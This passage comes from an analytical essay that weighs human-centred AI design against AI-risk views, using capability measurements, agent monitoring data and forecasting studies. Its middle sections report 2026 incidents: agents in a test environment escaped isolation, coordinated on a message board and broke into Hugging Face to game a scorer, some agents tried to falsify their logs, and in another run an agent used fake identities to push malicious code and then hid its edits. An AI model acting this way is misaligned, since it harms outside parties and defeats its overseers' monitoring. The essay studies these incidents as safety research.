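4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which can take this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half.

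On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong. Those two values give a $b$ of about 0.8, and the curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks. If the curve also held for very short tasks, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them properly. A long 50% horizon is therefore little reassurance for a clinic that wants 99 in 100 bookings to go right.

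The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

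| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

These values come from the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, which is why GPT-5's is longer than before. They increase at least 270-fold from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, in three years. The later values are very uncertain, though. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence left for setting an upper limit. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

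The 80% horizons are again much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's at about 4 hours, and it may be closer to 3.

### What the horizons leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. Ordinary work often depends on other people, earlier conversations or a goal that changes halfway through. The people METR times also have little background on each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when it was scored automatically.

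In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He argues that its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of people is small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks were of the lengths that mattered most for leading models at the time of publication, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many of those 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

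These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but Witkin's conclusion goes too far. A flawed test can still show change if its flaws stay roughly constant. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR biased the results by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

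Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not add the same difficulty each time, either. Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this estimate is right, some of the early growth was relatively easy to achieve, and the growth since then is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

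### How fast models improve

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) later estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. More recent estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that the faster pace will fade in 2026 or 2027. It attributes that pace to fast-growing spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can't keep growing faster than total spending for long.

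The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, jointly estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024.

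Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which fits METR's trend. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures rely heavily on tests that a computer can score. Equal gains in ECI points also needn't be equal gains in capability, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 needn't be the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

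Both measures support the risk researchers' expectation of rapid progress, and the ECI also gives some support to their expectation of generality. Neither refutes HCAI's assumption that people can judge a tool's results. METR and Epoch depend on tasks whose results someone has already worked out how to judge.

METR published new measurements in November 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. It also reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing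 what to test and recognising a good argument are close to the work HCAI researchers want to leave to people, though the models' weakness in 2026 doesn't show that this work will always need people.

AI may also be speeding up its own development, as DeepMind's safety researchers thought plausible. METR examined this with unusual access to Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. AI-assisted research may account for about 80% of the increase, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

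Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. The assessment makes the risk researchers' assumption about acceleration more credible, but a doubling of speed is far less than the runaway growth in some of their models.

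### Results at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often coding agents complete real tasks from the company's researchers. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

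Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the ECI to METR's scale gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected a gap of perhaps tenfold, because people who know a project work much faster than the contractors it timed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. But success on OpenAI's longer tasks at least doubled in seven months, so how slow progress looks depends on how reliable the work must be.

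Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap when testing six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. An employer's standard is higher than a benchmark's pass mark, and it includes knowing what colleagues need.

A model can even become less useful as its abilities improve. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's newest model, describes a system that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. His own impressions and other users' comments are weak evidence, but HCAI researchers would recognise the complaint.

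These findings mostly don't undermine the risk researchers' forecasts, since a short horizon can still double every few months. They do weaken the case for inferring workplace performance from benchmark scores. They also support HCAI's view that teams must test a system with its real users and tasks, however well it scored elsewhere.

### More code, flat profits

The effects of a faster tool can also disappear before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose work is described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

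Amdahl's law, used earlier in the case for agents, shows how this could happen. Suppose coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else about making software took as long as before. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time and planning, review and testing the other 64%. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest increase, 180%, and faster coding also changes how people divide their work. If the explanation is roughly right, better coding alone would help less and less, while an agent that could also plan and review might remove the bottleneck. Both HCAI and risk researchers could cite the result.

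Companies report a similar pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%. This counts against the expectation that greater capability would quickly affect profits, though the effects may have grown within that 37%, and many firms may not know how to measure them. A survey of profits also provides little evidence about misuse, since a criminal doesn't need a firm to reorganise its work. This weakens some writers' conclusion that slow adoption limits AI's power.

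Productivity is also getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers held back some tasks they expected AI to speed up, because its trials required them to do some of their tasks without AI. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done. Such trials could easily understate the benefit of AI.

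### A laboratory trial and its age

Biology offers the clearest comparison of test scores with skilled manual work. Leading models outperform experts on some benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and risk researchers fear that this could help a novice do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The experimenters randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone, and registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

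The share of novices who completed the whole sequence of tasks did not differ significantly between those with models (5.2%, about four people) and those without (6.6%, about five). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The novices with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The trial supports HCAI's view that a benchmark score can't replace a study of people using the tool, because it doesn't measure whether a novice asks the right question or has steady hands. The trial also weakens any forecast of danger that relies on benchmark scores alone. But it doesn't show what models could do for a trained biologist, and risk researchers' concern doesn't depend on most novices succeeding.

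The novices used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Between August 2025 and that February, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured for a public model rose from about three and a half hours to about twelve. HCAI's methods depend on researchers keeping up with such changes. A developer can review a week's chat records in days, but a laboratory trial takes months, and at the current pace its results will usually cover models that leading companies have already replaced.

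## AI agents and the assumption of human control

A chatbot's user can read an answer before acting on it, but an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone reviews them. HCAI researchers expect that people can keep control as this kind of automation grows, since Shneiderman treats control and automation as separate axes. Many AI risk researchers expect capable agents to take unauthorized actions when these help with a task. Neither expectation was easy to test in 2023, when the best model's task horizon was a few minutes. There was far more evidence by late 2026, much of it from accidents.

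Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots in 2023–2025 to coding agents in 2025–2026, and then to delegating work that takes hours. In CORE-Bench, one of the tests it cites, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

### How much direction agents still need

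In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. But the agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours.

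A researcher may intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, which shows a limit of its ability. She may also intervene because an early result has made her want a different experiment, as she would even with a very good human assistant. OpenAI's figure doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also covers only successful tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well people can stop an agent that is going wrong. OpenAI does report that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

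Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The word suggests more independence than its definition does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it refers to the second-highest level on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At this level, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. One level down, it does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of the measured work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

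Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A model that rated too generously would inflate the figures for both months, so the increase is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, if the rating method stayed the same.

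According to the same measurements, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system read the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people received about 50 of those.

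This is a version of Shneiderman's control center, but his pain pumps all did the same job, while Anthropic's agents do varied research. Anthropic's staff see about one transcript in 2,000, flagged by monitors. People are in charge, but their control depends on the monitors flagging the right 50 transcripts.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately in an isolated environment, but they found ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. They also gained access to some of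 OpenAI's own systems. An internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was responsible for most of this.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them probably had no part in it.

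The agents were trying to get credit for their tasks. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and had already found how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer key. OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Either way, the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained.

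One agent stopped because its instructions covered the test's target but not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it meant deceiving a real person.

The investigation's three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They didn't investigate the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own handling of the case. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than any account of why the agents under investigation acted as they did.

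### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
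|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused real-world harm.

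AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do, so the agents didn't break out of anything. It gave them no instructions against deceiving people because it thought models with alignment training wouldn't need them. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not characters in a test.

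The 9 runs in 43 don't give a dependable rate for Mythos 5. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. If the first agent had behaved, some of the later ones might have too.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The name fits both incidents because the agents pursued what people had asked for in ways nobody wanted.

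### A failure of supervision and responsibility

An HCAI researcher could argue that people caused these incidents by giving agents badly designed tasks and then not watching them. Shneiderman set out the principles behind this argument years earlier. OpenAI and AISI had some of the control he describes, since both chose the goal and could stop their agents. AISI terminated every run within an hour of its first alert. But for days nobody saw what the agents were doing. AISI's agents were active from 25 July until an alert on 28 July. OpenAI first became suspicious on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

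OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. It monitors the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it wasn't monitoring these evaluations. It later found that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents were also running without the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT has. When OpenAI restored these in a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

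Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that there were also warnings. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Much like the 737 MAX pilots, they had the power to intervene but didn't understand what they were seeing.

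The tasks were partly to blame. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some OpenAI model had solved. The people who set the tasks had given the agents no good way to report that a task was impossible, which a designer would see as a familiar mistake.

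This reading also places responsibility on people, as Shneiderman wants. In its summary, OpenAI refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed", the kind of language he has objected to since 1997. But people at OpenAI chose the tasks, left out the safeguards and let the June run continue. The company acknowledges much of this.

The argument fits AISI's case better than OpenAI's. AISI allowed internet access and gave no instruction against deceiving people, so it could have prevented much of the trouble by setting ordinary limits. OpenAI had denied many of these agents internet access and a way to communicate, but they obtained both. Better engineering might have stopped them, but Shneiderman's examples mostly concern machines, such as dishwashers, that don't look for ways around their controls.

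The hundredfold improvement is also less reassuring than it sounds, because part of it came from standing instructions, which work only if the model follows them. If a future model were less likely to follow instructions, this safeguard would weaken when people needed it most.

### Behavior that worsens with capability

A risk researcher would start by pointing out that the events are roughly what the older theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that they resemble Carlsmith's example of an electrical-grid AI that starts hacking. OpenAI's agents collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group, sometimes when these didn't help with their own tasks. AISI's agent was never told to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

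Training seems to have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack and found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but its tools could not set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI tries to correct faulty tasks like this one but says the scale of training makes it hard to catch them all.

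A designer can respond to that admission by saying that OpenAI rewarded the wrong behavior and should stop. A risk researcher can reply that developers will always reward some wrong behavior, because nobody can check millions of training attempts, and that a more capable model will find more loopholes. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, which is worrying because developers want agents that can work for longer.

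The same tendency also does more damage in a more capable system. OpenAI recalls an agent from about ten years ago that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but instead learned to collect the same targets over and over. That was funny and harmless, but in 2026 agents trying to get a score they had not earned broke into another company.

Agents may also become harder to supervise. Some researched how to falsify the records of their own actions because they thought the scorer would read those records. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, and that it saw little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers. The two accounts may be about different records. But if Wijk and colleagues are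 right, a person who reads a transcript can't assume that it shows what the agent did.

Some evidence points the other way. The technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Agents that refuse to join an attack or veto a deceptive email are also evidence against the view that agents are uniformly ruthless planners. But AISI found that impossible tasks weren't the whole explanation, because some agents exceeded their limits even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

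OpenAI has accepted much of both readings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### What would separate the readings

Better supervision and worsening behavior are compatible, so another incident wouldn't by itself show which reading is right. It helps to split the expected number of unsanctioned actions into three parts:

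$$\text{unsanctioned actions} = n \times r \times s$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks people give to agents, $r$ is the rate at which agents would take such actions without safeguards, and $s$ is the share that safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose a company gives agents a million tasks a month, $r$ is one in 1,000 and $s$ is one in 100. It should expect ten unsanctioned actions a month. If a more capable model raises $r$ to one in 100, it should expect 100, and if that model also gets around safeguards ten times as often, 1,000.

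Under the HCAI reading, good design can keep $s$ low and reduce $r$, whereas under the risk reading, one or both will rise with capability unless alignment research finds a way to prevent it. Researchers could estimate $r$ by giving successive models the same tasks under the same conditions. AISI's table is a rough first attempt. It shows a large difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have more to do with how each company trained its model than with which one is more capable. With so few connected events, any stronger conclusion would be risky.

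Another useful experiment would be to give agents only solvable tasks, clear limits and an easy way to stop. If unsanctioned actions almost disappeared and stayed rare in more capable models, that would strongly support the HCAI interpretation. If they still became more common with each new model, bad task design could no longer be the main explanation.

OpenAI's remedies will also provide a test. The company now rewards models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, and trains them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Success in the situations covered by this training would show only that the models had learned those cases. A much more informative test would be whether they also stop in unfamiliar situations, especially when cues suggest that nobody is watching. If a model behaved well only under observation, that would be strong evidence for the risk reading and would make all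 the other measurements less trustworthy.

The speed of human supervision also matters. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants machines to shut down the worst cases without waiting for a person. HCAI can accept this, as Shneiderman accepts airbags, but airbag designers know what a collision is, whereas a monitor has to detect misbehavior that its designers may never have seen. If people can still understand and correct the monitor's decisions afterwards, HCAI's expectation of human control still holds in a modified form. If they can't, they have delegated the supervision as well as the work.

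The companies hold most of the evidence. METR wants independent root-cause investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, The Decoder reports. Outsiders can't answer either question without access to a company's models and records. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning model behavior in September and said it would publish such reports regularly. They will be much more useful if they also include the number of runs and the safeguards in force, since six incidents in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than six in a billion.

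## Whether forecasts explain the disagreement

If different capability forecasts cause the dispute over AI risk, people who agree about how capable AI will become should mostly agree about how dangerous it will be. Premise 4 similarly claims that shared forecasts would remove most of the disagreement about priorities. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can make two whole fields adopt the same forecasts. It comes from a project in which opponents argued for two months, a survey of AI experts, and an analysis of arguments on a podcast.

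### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a large forecasting tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. Some critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the arguments for AI risk.

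FRI therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more help from moderators. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

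By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, but the forecasts had hardly moved. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI rather than to anything the skeptics had said. The two groups' final forecasts didn't overlap. The most worried skeptic forecast 2%, and the least worried concerned participant forecast 2.4%.

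The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things:

- devise effective strategies for replicating themselves;
- effectively acquire resources;
- avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild".

For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, which is where the 5% figure comes from.

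The 5% figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one was, so it doesn't mean that capabilities explain only 5% of the dispute. The median skeptic gave "yes" a 1% chance, and an event that would change everyone's mind can score low if hardly anyone expects it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point in its summary, that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer in expectation, because otherwise they would already disagree less.

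Premise 4 is about what each side would believe if they shared a forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues also collected evidence on this by asking participants to assume that an event had happened and then estimate the risk again. These are some of the medians, with the concerned group's first.

| Event | Chance of the event | Chance of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| "AI writes AI" (the study's label), by 2030 | 10% / 2% | 30% / 0.21% |
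| Evaluators find the three dangerous abilities, by 2030 | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Economic growth above 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment, by 2030 | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |

If both groups assume that "AI writes AI", their median risk estimates are still almost 30 percentage points apart. Finding the dangerous abilities would raise the median skeptic's estimate about tenfold but still leave a gap of 24 points. Solving alignment would bring the groups much closer, because the concerned group's median would fall to 2%. But whether alignment will be solved is a different question from how capable AI will be, and the groups already agree on how likely a solution is.

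A defender of premise 4 can reply that the participants may have pictured different events, a problem Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A worried person told that an AI had resisted being shut down might imagine it holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine something that barely met the definition. They would then be answering the same question about different AI systems.

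The incidents of July 2026 probably don't settle the question about dangerous abilities. OpenAI's agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, which is relevant to acquiring resources. But the question also covers replication and avoiding deactivation, and AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of its first alert. An evaluator would also have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. How hard that standard is to meet depends on how one reads the conditions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thinks that, for models built to run on specialised hardware, meeting one version of the third condition would take a team of human engineers. Even a clear "yes" would probably change the skeptics' minds less than the concerned group might hope, if their answers from 2023 still hold.

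Each group's most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the concerned group's was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. Participants might simply defer to these people, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take such a change as a sign of important new information. Either way, a researcher may be less likely to change her view after seeing a better forecast than after people she trusts change theirs.

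### Swapping the capability forecasts

The two groups already agreed on one important capability forecast. The study defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%.

This makes it possible to estimate how much the forecast contributes to the gap. If AI can't cause an existential catastrophe before it is powerful in this sense, then:

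$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{powerful AI})$$

The last term is each group's catastrophe forecast divided by its capability forecast. This is 0.12% divided by 0.90, or about 0.13%, for the skeptics, and 20% divided by 0.88, or about 23%, for the concerned group. We can then swap the two groups' capability forecasts while keeping each group's view of what would follow.

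| | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, with own capability forecast | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points |
| Catastrophe given powerful AI | 0.13% | 22.7% | 22.6 points |
| Catastrophe, with the other group's capability forecast | 0.117% | 20.5% | 20.3 points |

Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens once powerful AI exists. Swapping the two groups' forecasts of whether powerful AI will arrive makes the gap in their risk estimates slightly wider, because the skeptics thought it a little more likely. A skeptic who became certain of powerful AI would raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

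This calculation is only illustrative, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three people give powerful AI chances of 40%, 90% and 95%, and catastrophe chances of 20%, 30% and 10%. Dividing the median catastrophe forecast by the median capability forecast gives 22%. Dividing each person's catastrophe forecast by their own capability forecast gives 50%, 33% and 11%, with a median of 33%. The true figures for FRI's participants could differ from those in the table in the same way. But only a very unusual set of answers would remove a difference of about 170-fold.

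The more serious limitation is that people who give the same 90% forecast can have different expectations. If powerful AI arrives in 2040, there are sixty years for something to go wrong before 2100, compared with five if it arrives in 2095. Some skeptics also thought that people would still have to do a "long tail" of tasks, and that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm. They may have had a much less capable system in mind than the concerned group did.

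### The long wait after human-level AI

Forecasts of how far AI will surpass human ability could therefore matter a great deal, even if the groups agree that AI will reach human level. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants when, if ever, they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet that description, AI would need at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

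This difference could explain much of the dispute about the risk this century. If AI doesn't become dominant until 2450, it is unlikely to wipe people out by 2100. One skeptic wrote that their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The groups' forecasts were also much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. The skeptics' median probability for at least one of these outcomes was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%.

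This is the study's best support for premise 4, but the thousand-year figures cover more than existential catastrophe. Disagreement about whether humanity would survive a disaster doesn't explain most of the gap between the forecasts for the period before 2100. When participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

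The dates also depend on whether forecasters expect humans to stay in control, as well as on how capable they expect AI to become. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) EA Forum summary asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people deferred to AI advisers that really served their interests, or gradually turned themselves into AIs. Two people with identical capability forecasts could give dates centuries apart if only one expected humans to keep power. The commenter would have preferred to ask when AI would be as far beyond people as people are beyond field mice. Without forecasts of that kind, it's unclear how much of the 405-year difference is about capability. FRI says it needs more research to explain why skeptics expect such a long wait between powerful AI and AI that dominates the future.

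Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Only the first is clearly a forecast of AI capabilities, though the third partly depends on them. Ezra Karger, one of the study's leaders, described similar differences in an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. He said skeptics expected more gradual change and a more resilient world.

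### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores shorter-term forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and finds that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
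|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

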